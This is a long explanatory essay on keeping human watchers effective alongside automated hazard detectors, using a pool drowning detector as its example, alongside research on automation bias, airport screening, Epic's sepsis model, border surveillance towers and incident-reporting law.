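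The pool's figures partly support the argument. Without a detector, the lifeguard's watching prevents 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06 deaths a year, or one every 17 years. With a detector, and staff who deal with 95% of flagged swimmers in time, the lifeguard's own watching helps only in the 12 submersions in 100 that the detector misses and the lifeguard catches. That prevents one death every 83 years. If some of the lifeguard's attention would prevent more deaths elsewhere, for example by finding the parent of a toddler alone in the water, the lifeguard should move it there.

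But this justifies looking less only when people have something more useful to do. A lifeguard who chats to a colleague instead of watching gives up the same protection without helping the swimmers in any other way. The lifeguard also gets the rest while the swimmers bear the risk, so the lifeguard may choose to watch less than the swimmers need. And to judge how much to watch, people need to know the detector's miss rate, which they can't learn from the fact that it usually raises no alarm. People who have been told that a detector is nearly perfect may watch far too little, even if their choice is reasonable given what they know.

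Moray and Inagaki objected that nobody had calculated how often people in the 1993 experiments should have checked the gauges. This weakens the claim that those people were complacent, but not the finding that they missed more faults. A swimmer on the bottom of a pool is in the same danger whether the lifeguard was complacent or had sensibly looked somewhere else, so a manager needs to know r in either case.

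A study that could settle the question at pools would need several measurements:

- **Hazards without alerts.** Researchers would stage submersions with the alarm secretly turned off, and record how many the lifeguards found in time.
- **The same hazards without a detector.** Otherwise a low score might only mean that the hazards were hard to see.
- **Where lifeguards look.** Eye trackers would show whether they had stopped scanning the water or had looked at the casualty without recognising the danger.
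- **A benchmark for sensible watching.** Researchers would calculate it from the detector's miss rate and the value of the lifeguards' other duties, then compare it with how often lifeguards actually looked.

The study would also have to last months, since lifeguards may watch carefully in the first week with a new detector and less carefully after a quiet summer. Staged hazards would have to be rare, because people who face one every hour will start to expect them.

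That makes the study slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in r from 60% to 30%, researchers would need about 40 staged hazards with a detector and 40 without. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 of each. A single pool could run the smaller study over a year or two, but the larger one would need several pools working together.

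## Keeping people watching

A manager who installs a detector this year can't wait months for a study, and has to choose among remedies that researchers have mostly tested outside pools. A few of them help people catch hazards the machine misses. Others change only what people say about the machine or where they look, while r, the share of unflagged hazards that people catch in time, may keep falling.

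### Warning people that the machine makes mistakes

The easiest remedy is a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified pictures of cells as positive or negative for an invented disease, according to which of two colours was more common. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 pictures and got 10 wrong, all of the same kind. People then classified 25 more without the AI.

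| Experiment | What the warned group read | Errors where the AI was wrong, no warning | Errors where the AI was wrong, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 29% | 13% |
| 1 (same students) | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 29% | 20% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 30% | 17% |
| 3 (243 people online) | Same as experiment 2 | 35% | 32% |

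The general warning almost halved the errors in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third. The third experiment also included a group who worked without the AI, and they got only 4% of the same pictures wrong. People who used the AI and were warned were eight times as likely to get them wrong. The difference between the two wordings in the first experiment could be due to chance.

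In the second and third experiments, the AI labeled diseased samples healthy for half of the participants who used it and healthy samples diseased for the rest. Vicente and Matute found no reliable difference in how often the two groups followed it. That may not apply to lifeguards, because the participants weren't clinicians and had no real patients. The AI also printed "negative" above every sample it missed, whereas a pool detector stays silent when it misses someone.

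In the first experiment, students who were given no figure for the AI's error rate followed its wrong labels most often, even though they afterwards estimated the rate more accurately than either of the informed groups. They guessed 22%, and the true rate was 17%. A survey in which lifeguards say they know the detector makes mistakes is therefore weak evidence that they are watching for those mistakes.

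A manager should still tell staff that the detector misses about one swimmer in five, because doing so takes almost no effort, but assuming that this raises r would be rash. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That looks too pessimistic for one kind of training.

### Letting people see it fail

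In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's air supply. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenters made sure those students knew about the misses.

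In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. Those who had experienced misses had also checked more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

This is the most direct evidence that a remedy can help people catch what a machine misses. It comes from two groups of about a dozen people in a 100-minute test, so the numbers at a pool would probably differ. The gap had also closed by the aid's second miss, when 22% and 18% failed to notice, presumably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first miss. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether it had failed before, and likewise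 found that earlier failures had a stronger effect than time spent with the aid. Lifeguards can't rely on learning this way, because the first real miss may kill someone.

The lesson is also narrow. About three quarters of the students accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, whichever training they had received. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but apparently watched no more closely when the aid was silent. So a lifeguard who has experienced hundreds of false alarms hasn't necessarily learned to watch for drownings the detector misses.

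The manager of the example pool already has training material in the recordings of the 100 hazards staged before installation. If the detector misses about 20 of them, new lifeguards could watch those recordings, try to find the dummy or actor in trouble in each, and then learn that the detector never sounded. No one knows how long the effect of this training would last, so an interval of a few months between sessions is a guess.

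### Planting false hazards

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and planting extra ones should counter that. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in pictures, only one in ten of which had a T. Adding 50 pictures with a T to a run of 250, and pointing out the target after each answer, helped the students find more of the other Ts, with little change in false alarms.

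Later experiments used two targets, a T and an O. In one experiment, 80% of the planted pictures showed the same target. Detection of that target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Students got no better at detecting a target that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the students looked first at things that resembled the planted target and didn't search more of each picture. A pool that always sinks the same dummy in the deep end may therefore teach lifeguards to find that dummy there without making them better at spotting a child floating face down in the shallows.

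Airports have planted hazards for years, a practice called **threat image projection**. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report it, the machine shows that it was planted. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 3% of bags had a planted image.

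The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. Screeners found 79% of these items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Screeners who scored better on the planted images were also more likely to find the real items, so the scores measure something useful, but that doesn't prove that planting images makes screeners better. Becker and colleagues cite more direct support from research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't.

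Planting fake threats in X-ray images can backfire. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% looked wrong or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for flaws in the fakes instead of for weapons. Buser and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a screener who has only ever seen planted threats reports a suspicious bag, learns that the machine planted nothing, and concludes that the bag is safe.

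*The Influence of Simulated Drowning Audits on Lifeguard Surveillance and Swimmer Risk-Taking* (Schwebel, Jones and colleagues, 2011) studied drills at 14 pool sites in Alabama. Supervisors arrived unannounced, dropped a dummy in the water and told the lifeguards to rescue it. Before the drills, observers posing as swimmers found lifeguards looking at their own zone in 84% of checks. This rose to 93% a few days after the drill and 95% about a month later. Swimmers also took fewer risks after the drills.

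The lifeguards didn't scan faster, though, and the study didn't measure whether they noticed more. Because the supervisor announced the dummy, the drill tested rescue, not detection. The study also had no comparison group of pools without drills. It is still fair evidence that drills get lifeguards to face the water.

Drills also carry risks. According to Aquatics Guide (2019), swimmers behave differently around a lifelike dummy even when staff ask them to ignore it, so a lifeguard may react to the swimmers and not the dummy. Water Safety Guy objects that a drill takes the lifeguard away from real swimmers. If the alarm sounds for every dummy, lifeguards also learn to wait for it, and they get more alerts when nobody is in danger.

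Frequent drills also mean that a still body in the water is usually a dummy. With one drill a week, the example pool would have 250 dummies for every real life-threatening submersion. A lifeguard who assumes it's another drill and finishes a conversation before responding is more dangerous than one who has never had a drill. Staff need a rule to treat every body in the water as a swimmer until somebody has touched it.

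### Working without the machine's answer

The machine's answer can't shape people's first look if they have to make up their own minds before seeing it. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' X-ray study worked in this order, and the AI's wrong answers made them only slightly less accurate. But nobody saw the AI's answer first, so the study doesn't show that the order helped.

Holding back the AI's output until a person has formed an opinion suits a clinic, where each patient needs a decision. At a pool, delaying an alert this way would use up seconds the swimmer needs. The pool manager can withhold only reassuring information, by keeping "all clear" messages off the screens and having lifeguards say whether their zone is clear before they look at the coverage map.

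Lifeguards could also work without the detector for a while, to keep the habit of finding hazards for themselves. Vicente and Matute's third experiment suggests that people don't regain this habit immediately. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had received no warning still misjudged 24% of pictures of the kind the AI had mislabelled, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI. The warning did seem to help here, as people who had read it misjudged 15%.

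Switching the detector off for one hour in a 70-hour week would add about 0.4 percentage points to the example pool's average joint miss rate. To offset that, r would have to rise by about two points for the rest of the week, which seems possible but is unproven. It would be better to keep the detector running and send its alerts only to the duty manager, who stands at the poolside for that hour and passes them on.

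### Shorter watches

Rotating staff counters fading attention. Mackworth's observers did best in their first half hour, so replacing them every half hour might have reduced their misses. Royal Life Saving Australia's *New Lifeguard Supervision Research from RLSSUK Confirms Supervision Practices* recommends changing posts every 20 minutes if possible, within a range of 5 to 30 minutes. It also recommends that lifeguards change position, posture or scanning pattern every five minutes and take the most demanding post when they return from a break. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study also changed positions about every 20 minutes.

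Rotation requires another trained person on each shift and three handovers an hour, and after each handover the new lifeguard doesn't yet know which swimmers have been struggling. Moving a lifeguard from the chair to a bank of screens doesn't give them a rest, because they are still watching. Rotation also doesn't address the other causes of inattention, so a rested lifeguard who assumes the pool is safe when the detector is silent will still look away.

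### Holding people to account

Managers often respond to a missed hazard by making somebody answerable for the next one. Becker and colleagues note that filming people while they searched improved their detection overall but left them just as prone to miss rare targets. Making people answerable can also lead them to follow an AI against their own judgement. Vicente and Matute suggest that some do this because they fear being held responsible for contradicting it.

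Dummy drills can't score individual lifeguards accurately enough to penalize them fairly. Buser and colleagues found that even a rough ranking of screeners took about 100 planted images each, and that more were needed before a score should have consequences. A lifeguard who gets one drill a month would need about eight years to reach 100. The manager can judge the average for all the pool's lifeguards much sooner.

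Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. This happens to a lifeguard whose chair faces a blind spot. The manager, not the lifeguard, can be held to account for r, because the manager decides the rota, the chair's position and how many swimmers to admit.

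### Giving the watcher an active task

In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments, when people's only job was to watch, they caught the faults a machine missed. The first step is therefore to relieve watchers of other jobs, such as selling goggles or answering the phone.

The second is to change the question people answer. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item most like a target in every picture, instead of deciding whether a target was present. The tendency to miss rare targets disappeared, but it returned in a later experiment that then asked people whether the item they had picked was a target. An airport can't search a bag every time a screener picks the most suspicious object, but a lifeguard can take a second look at a swimmer with little effort.

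A lifeguard could therefore keep judging which swimmer in each third of the pool most needs help, and name that swimmer to the next lifeguard at the handover. This is harder to do without looking than ticking a box. It could still fail if the lifeguard keeps picking the same nervous beginner all afternoon. Nobody appears to have tested it at a pool.

### Screens after the 10:20 rule

Some lifeguards in ukactive's survey had tried to follow the ten-second scanning rule while splitting each scan between the water and the detector's screens. RLSS UK's *Removal of 10:20 system of bather supervision in HSE HSG179* explains that the society replaced the rule with "Natural Scan: 20" in July 2023, after the research by Smith and colleagues, and that HSE has since removed the rule from its own guidance. Lifeguards now scan their zone continuously, and operators must still ensure that lifeguards can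 reach any part of it within 20 seconds.

A lifeguard who is scanning the water continuously cannot spare even five seconds for a screen. APSE's *Technology in Swimming Pools* (2025) says a detector's primary function at a pool with lifeguards is to support and alert them, and a tone and a location can do that without a monitor beside the chair. Royal Life Saving Australia's *Supervision with Technology* says that anyone watching screens should be trained to recognise an emergency in the water and able to contact the lifeguards immediately, which describes a second person rather than a lifeguard dividing their attention.

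### A week at the example pool

Suppose the pool is open 70 hours a week with three trained staff on each shift: one watching, one on the poolside ready to help and one away from the water.

| Duty | How often | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Change of watcher | Every 20 minutes | The person returning from the break watches next |
| Change of position or scan | Every 5 minutes | Stand, walk or start from the other end |
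| Handover | At each change | Say whether the bottom is clear and name the swimmers most in need of help, without using a screen |
| Silent drill | Twice a week | The detector's alert goes only to the duty manager |
| Alarm drill | Once a week | The alarm sounds as usual |
| Practice hour | Once a week | All alerts go to the duty manager, at the poolside |

The drills should come at unpredictable times, with at least one in a busy session. They should vary the body, place and behaviour, and include spots where the detector failed its tests. An extra lifeguard who knows about the drill watches the real swimmers. Redwoods Group's *Lifeguard Training*, an insurer's guide, advises discussing each drill with the lifeguard afterwards and recording the result.

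The silent drills measure r. A lifeguard who needs 20 seconds to reach a swimmer has to set off within 40 seconds of the swimmer going under to arrive within 60, so a later start counts as a miss. If the manager has raised c, the share of flagged swimmers whom staff reach in time, to 97.5%, r must reach 60% to meet the 10% target for the joint miss rate.

Ten weeks give a batch of 20 silent drills. **If lifeguards catch eight or fewer, the manager has to change something.** A team that catches 60% on average would score that low only about 6% of the time, while a team that had slipped to 30% would do so 89% of the time. This rule would usually miss a fall to 50% in a single batch, but a stricter one, such as acting on 11 or fewer, would flag a team that still catches 60% two times in five.

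The manager should first fix whatever keeps lifeguards from seeing the water, such as extra duties or a badly placed chair, and then add a lifeguard or admit fewer swimmers. A sterner memo should come last, because warnings achieve little. Measuring c with alarm drills will take a long time, because even 50 drills in a year without a failure would show only that c is probably above 94%.

Three drills a week are too few to make hazards feel common. At 22 seconds a scan, there are about 11,000 scans a week, so drills are far rarer than the one picture in six that Becker and colleagues planted. The manager can use the drills mainly to measure how many swimmers the staff would miss.

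### Designing for a lifeguard who doesn't notice

There is no good evidence that any of these remedies keeps r high for years at a place where almost nothing happens. Gaube and colleagues accept that in some settings people may be unable to provide effective oversight. A cautious manager can therefore set r to zero and ask what else would have to change to keep deaths to one in 100 years.

Staff still answer alarms in this calculation, and deal with 95% of flagged swimmers in time:

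| Detection | Joint miss rate if nobody notices anything unprompted | Most life-threatening submersions the pool can have |
|---|---|---|
| Present detector (80%) | 24% | One in 12 years |
| Second sensor catches half of what the first misses | 14.5% | One in 7 years |
| Second sensor catches three quarters of what the first misses | 10% | One in 5 years |

The pool now has one such submersion every five years. With the present detector alone, the pool would have to prevent more than half of these submersions. It could test children's swimming before letting them into deep water, give weak swimmers buoyancy aids, require an adult within arm's reach of each small child, and close the deep end when the pool is crowded. ukactive's 2026 guidance for pools without lifeguards similarly combines design features and admissions policies with detectors and trained responders.

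A second sensor leaves the pool with less to prevent only if it finds swimmers the first one misses. A wristband that sounds an alarm when its wearer has been underwater too long might do that in a crowd, where another camera would probably have the same blocked view. If the manager can afford only one change, the evidence for a second sensor should come from testing it on staged hazards that the first detector missed.

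This design keeps the lifeguard but changes the job to walking the poolside, moving weak swimmers to shallower water and going in when the alarm sounds. If the lifeguard also spots a swimmer whom both sensors missed, the pool is safer than calculated.

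## Finding missed hazards after installation

The manager of the example pool estimated the detector's sensitivity from hazards staged before installation. The lighting, the swimmers and the software may all have changed since then, so somebody has to keep checking whether the detector still finds four in five hazards. The detector's own records aren't enough to check this, because a missed hazard produces no alert to record.

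### What the alert log leaves out

A manager who checks every alert in the log can count the true alerts, but not the hazards that triggered no alert. *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department* examined a hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers reviewed the records of all 795 patients who had triggered an alert and found sepsis in 355 (45%). They couldn't calculate the alert's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it detected, because they had checked only a sample of the patients who hadn't triggered it.

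To find misses, the manager needs evidence that doesn't depend on the detector:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Injury and near-miss records | People who needed help when there was no alert | Hazards nobody noticed |
| Random review of unflagged footage | Hazards that both the detector and the staff missed | Anything out of the camera's view |
| Staged hazards | Misses among hazards of a known number and kind | Differences between a dummy and a real casualty |
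| A second, independent sensor | Hazards that only the second sensor found | Hazards that neither sensor can find |

Injury records alone are misleading because they omit swimmers who were rescued unharmed. Suppose ten swimmers get into trouble. The detector flags eight, whom staff rescue unharmed, and misses two, who are hurt. Anyone who counts only injuries will find two hazards, both missed, and conclude that the detector catches nothing. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors who act on a prediction may prevent the outcome that would have proved it right. Staff should record every swimmer who needed help, hurt or not, and whether a person or the detector noticed first.

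Random review works where hazards are common. Suppose a camera at a loading yard flags 60 real hazards in a month and leaves 10,000 clips unflagged. A reviewer watches 500 of those clips, chosen at random, and finds two missed hazards. That suggests about 40 misses in all and a sensitivity of 60%. But because the estimate rests on only two misses, the true total could be anywhere from about 5 to 144, and the sensitivity from 29% to 92%.

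At the example pool, the detector misses one life-threatening submersion every 25 years, so someone who reviewed 1% of the footage would find one about every 2,500 years. The reviewer could focus on clips that scored just below the alarm threshold, where misses are more likely, but would then overlook any submersion the detector had scored at zero.

Drills suit the pool better. The weekly plan in the previous section includes three, which makes 50 about every four months, and the log records whether the detector flagged each one in time. The manager could investigate whenever the detector misses 15 or more in a batch of 50. A detector that still catches 80% of these hazards would miss that many in only about 6% of batches, while one that had slipped to 66% would do so in about three-quarters of them. Each batch needs the same mix of places, bodies and crowding, because a harder batch would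 produce more misses even if the detector hadn't changed.

### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

Two independent lists of hazards can also give an estimate of how many hazards both lists missed. Suppose a warehouse camera looks for people walking in front of forklifts, while supervisors keep their own list without seeing the camera's alerts. With false alarms removed, the camera's list has 40 hazards, the supervisors' list has 30, and 24 are on both.

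The camera found 24 of the supervisors' 30 hazards, or 80%. If it found the same share of all hazards, then its 40 are 80% of the total, and the total is 50:

total hazards = camera's finds × supervisors' finds / found by both = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different hazards. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, so about 4 hazards are on neither list. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, since 24 out of 30 is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 61% to 92%.

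A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the camera and the supervisors miss hazards independently. Here is another warehouse with exactly the same lists, where some hazards are hard for both to see:

| | Clear view | Poor view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that occurred | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Found by the camera | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Found by the supervisors | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Found by both | 21 | 3 | 24 |
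| Found by neither | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The manager would again estimate 50 hazards, with 4 missed by both, but there were actually 56, with 10 missed by both. The camera's true sensitivity was 71%. Doing the calculation separately for each column gives the right totals, 32 and 24, but only a manager who knows what makes hazards hard to see can divide them this way. A worker hidden from everybody behind a rack appears on neither list, so no calculation of this kind can reveal that miss.

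Supervisors who look up whenever the alarm sounds will also list hazards the camera found. That increases the overlap between the two lists and makes the camera look better than it is. If supervisors spend most of their time in aisles the camera can't see, the overlap shrinks and the estimate of misses is too high. A second sensor that records silently avoids the first problem, though it may share the camera's blind spots.

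Life-threatening submersions at the example pool are far too rare for this method. The manager could apply it to all cases where a swimmer needs a lifeguard's help, if the detector is designed to flag them.

### Epic's sepsis alert

Hospitals can count misses more easily than pools can, because they keep records on every patient, including those who never triggered an alert. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

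*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). Yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in good time, so it gave doctors little help with the cases they were slow to treat.

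A common measure of a prediction model is how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't, with guessing at 50%. Epic had reported 76 to 83% for its sepsis model, but the Michigan researchers found 63%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and treated the moment a clinician intervened as its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. A model tested only against the cases doctors recognised isn't penalised for missing the ones they overlooked, and an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is too late to be much use.

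*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested Epic's sepsis model on data from before treatment. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the model's accuracy was 62% before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. One of the researchers suspected that the model had partly been detecting doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients.

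By then Epic had released a second version of its sepsis model, which it tunes on each hospital's past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found the second version better than the original on every measure at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

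The new version still needs local testing. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, and its staff would have noticed only a welcome drop in alerts.

Even the 60% is too high, because it leaves out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. The model can't score these patients reliably. They made up 10 to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and if they count as misses, the model caught 42 to 54% of all cases. The study's definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so the figures leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

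The results also depend on what a tester counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version scored 86% on the ranking measure when researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 62% when they counted every prediction. The second count gave about 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital should ask which count a supplier used before comparing that supplier's figures with anyone else's.

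### When to test again

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one, because patients, treatments and measurements change. This gradual or sudden loss of accuracy is called drift. It needn't follow a calendar. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration, but treated the pandemic period that followed separately, as a time of sudden change. An annual test could miss a sudden change for months, so a pool manager should also test after any change that could affect what the camera records or how the model interprets it:

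| Change | What to do before relying on the detector again |
|---|---|
| New lights, a repainted floor or a moved camera | Stage hazards in the affected areas, at the affected times of day |
| A new slide, inflatable or lane layout | Stage hazards beside and behind it, with swimmers in the water |
| New clothing, such as a swimming club's new kit | Stage hazards in that clothing |
| A software update | Run it on saved recordings, then stage hazards at the pool |
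| A new alarm threshold | Repeat both the hazard test and the false-alarm trial |

Saved recordings make updates much easier to check. Suppose the old software caught 80 of the 100 hazards staged before installation and the new version catches 84. The new version might catch ten that the old one missed and miss six that the old one caught. If those six are all small children in the shallow end, the manager has good reason to refuse the update, even though it catches more hazards overall. The supplier shouldn't have copies of these recordings, because a model trained on them could pass without being any better at finding swimmers.

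Each alert and incident record should include the software version. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 paper on medical AI, notes that records often don't link software updates to the incidents that follow them, which makes a bad update hard to identify.

Software can also monitor the images and scores for signs of drift, such as a gradual fall in the average score. Such a sign is a good reason to run a test, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that indirect checks like these can miss important drift, while direct checks require data on what happened to each patient. It adds that American and European regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to do it.

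One named person, normally the pool manager, should approve every change to the threshold. Lifeguards, who notice false alarms far more than misses, can ask for a change but shouldn't make one. The supplier shouldn't be able to change the threshold remotely without the manager's written consent. For each change, the manager should record the old and new values, the reason and the test results.

### Deaths near border towers

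In September 2026, MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego published an investigation into deaths near surveillance towers on the US border with Mexico. Many of these towers use AI to detect people and alert Border Patrol agents. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) describes the case of José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico on 8 April 2024 within range of three towers. Workers at a landfill spotted him before the Border Patrol did, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026). He died of exposure, and his body lay 360 feet (110 metres) from the nearest tower.

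The journalists compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains were discovered with the positions of nearly 600 towers. They found that more than 1,050 people had died within the towers' advertised range between 2015 and early 2026, mostly outside the towers' blind spots. Current and former agents and officials described software that mistook groups of people for cattle, towers that failed to record crossings, and agents who were too stretched to respond to alerts.

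A death near a tower doesn't prove that the tower failed to detect the person. The tower may have raised an alert that nobody answered, or been out of order, like the failed cameras described earlier. Anduril, which makes the newest towers, also says that an incident near one doesn't mean it missed a detection. The deaths can't be used to calculate a miss rate either, because there is no matching count of people in danger whom the towers detected and agents reached. The government also puts towers where people cross, so some deaths would occur near them even if the system worked well.

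If the person was alive and in trouble within view of a working tower, such a death proves only that the tower and the agents together failed to help in time. That is still serious, and it counts as a joint miss, as defined for the pool, whichever of them was at fault. Terrain could have blocked the camera's view in some of these deaths, but probably not most. Newsroom America's *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that at least 138 sets of remains were found within range of a tower along the California border in four years. The journalists estimated that more than half lay where a camera would have had a clear view.

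Outsiders have almost no way to determine whether the towers missed these people or agents failed to respond. The Border Patrol doesn't disclose which alerts came in around the time of a death, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). Its parent agency, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), could compare each death with its own alerts and repair records. But sources told the journalists that CBP had never done such an audit, although it had been able to since at least 2015, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). CBP says it evaluates the towers on detection and on how well agents coordinate their response, among other things.

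The agency usually deletes footage after 30 days unless it opens an internal review. Some bodies lay unnoticed for weeks or months, so the footage may be gone before anyone knows to look for it. A government document quoted by EFF says Anduril's towers store images as individual events that agents can replay. If the towers save only what the software detects, there may be no footage of the people it misses.

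The records of deaths have gaps too. The journalists call their own count an undercount, partly because they could map only about 600 of the government's roughly 800 towers. The US Government Accountability Office has found that many deaths never reached the Border Patrol's tracking system. Its *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) also reports that the border agency's 2025 report to Congress left out required information about rescue beacons, including how often people used them.

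Staff at the example pool would learn of a drowning immediately, but a parent might complain weeks later that a lifeguard had been slow to notice a struggling child. The manager should therefore set a retention period for footage and alert logs that allows for late complaints, and have staff save the relevant records as soon as a complaint arrives.

### What the law requires after a miss

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Suppliers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Suppliers must also monitor how their systems perform in use. An organisation that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the supplier and then the authorities. Serious incidents include any incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health.

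The supplier must report the incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. The supplier must also investigate and correct the problem, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

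Because of the postponement described earlier, these duties apply to few hazard detectors, if any, until December 2027 or later. Even then, they probably won't cover a pool detector. The manufacturer of a sepsis alert sold in the EU as a medical device must already report incidents under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which sets the same limits of 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 for deaths.

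Britain's main reporting rules, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR), apply whether or not AI was involved. If a work-related accident kills a member of the public, or injures one who then goes straight to hospital for treatment, whoever controls the premises must notify the authorities without delay, send a report within 10 days, and keep a record for at least three years. A drowning may count as work-related if poor supervision or faulty equipment contributed to it, and the manager may not know whether either did until someone checks the detector's log and footage.

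RIDDOR doesn't cover cases where the detector misses a swimmer but a lifeguard rescues them unharmed, although these are the most useful misses to learn from, because nobody has died. The manager should still investigate, because the pool's risk assessment may need a review. RIDDOR also doesn't require the manager to tell the supplier or other pools. A purchase contract can require each pool to report its misses to the supplier, and the supplier to warn every customer using the same software. An update that makes the detector miss children at one pool may do the same at all the others.
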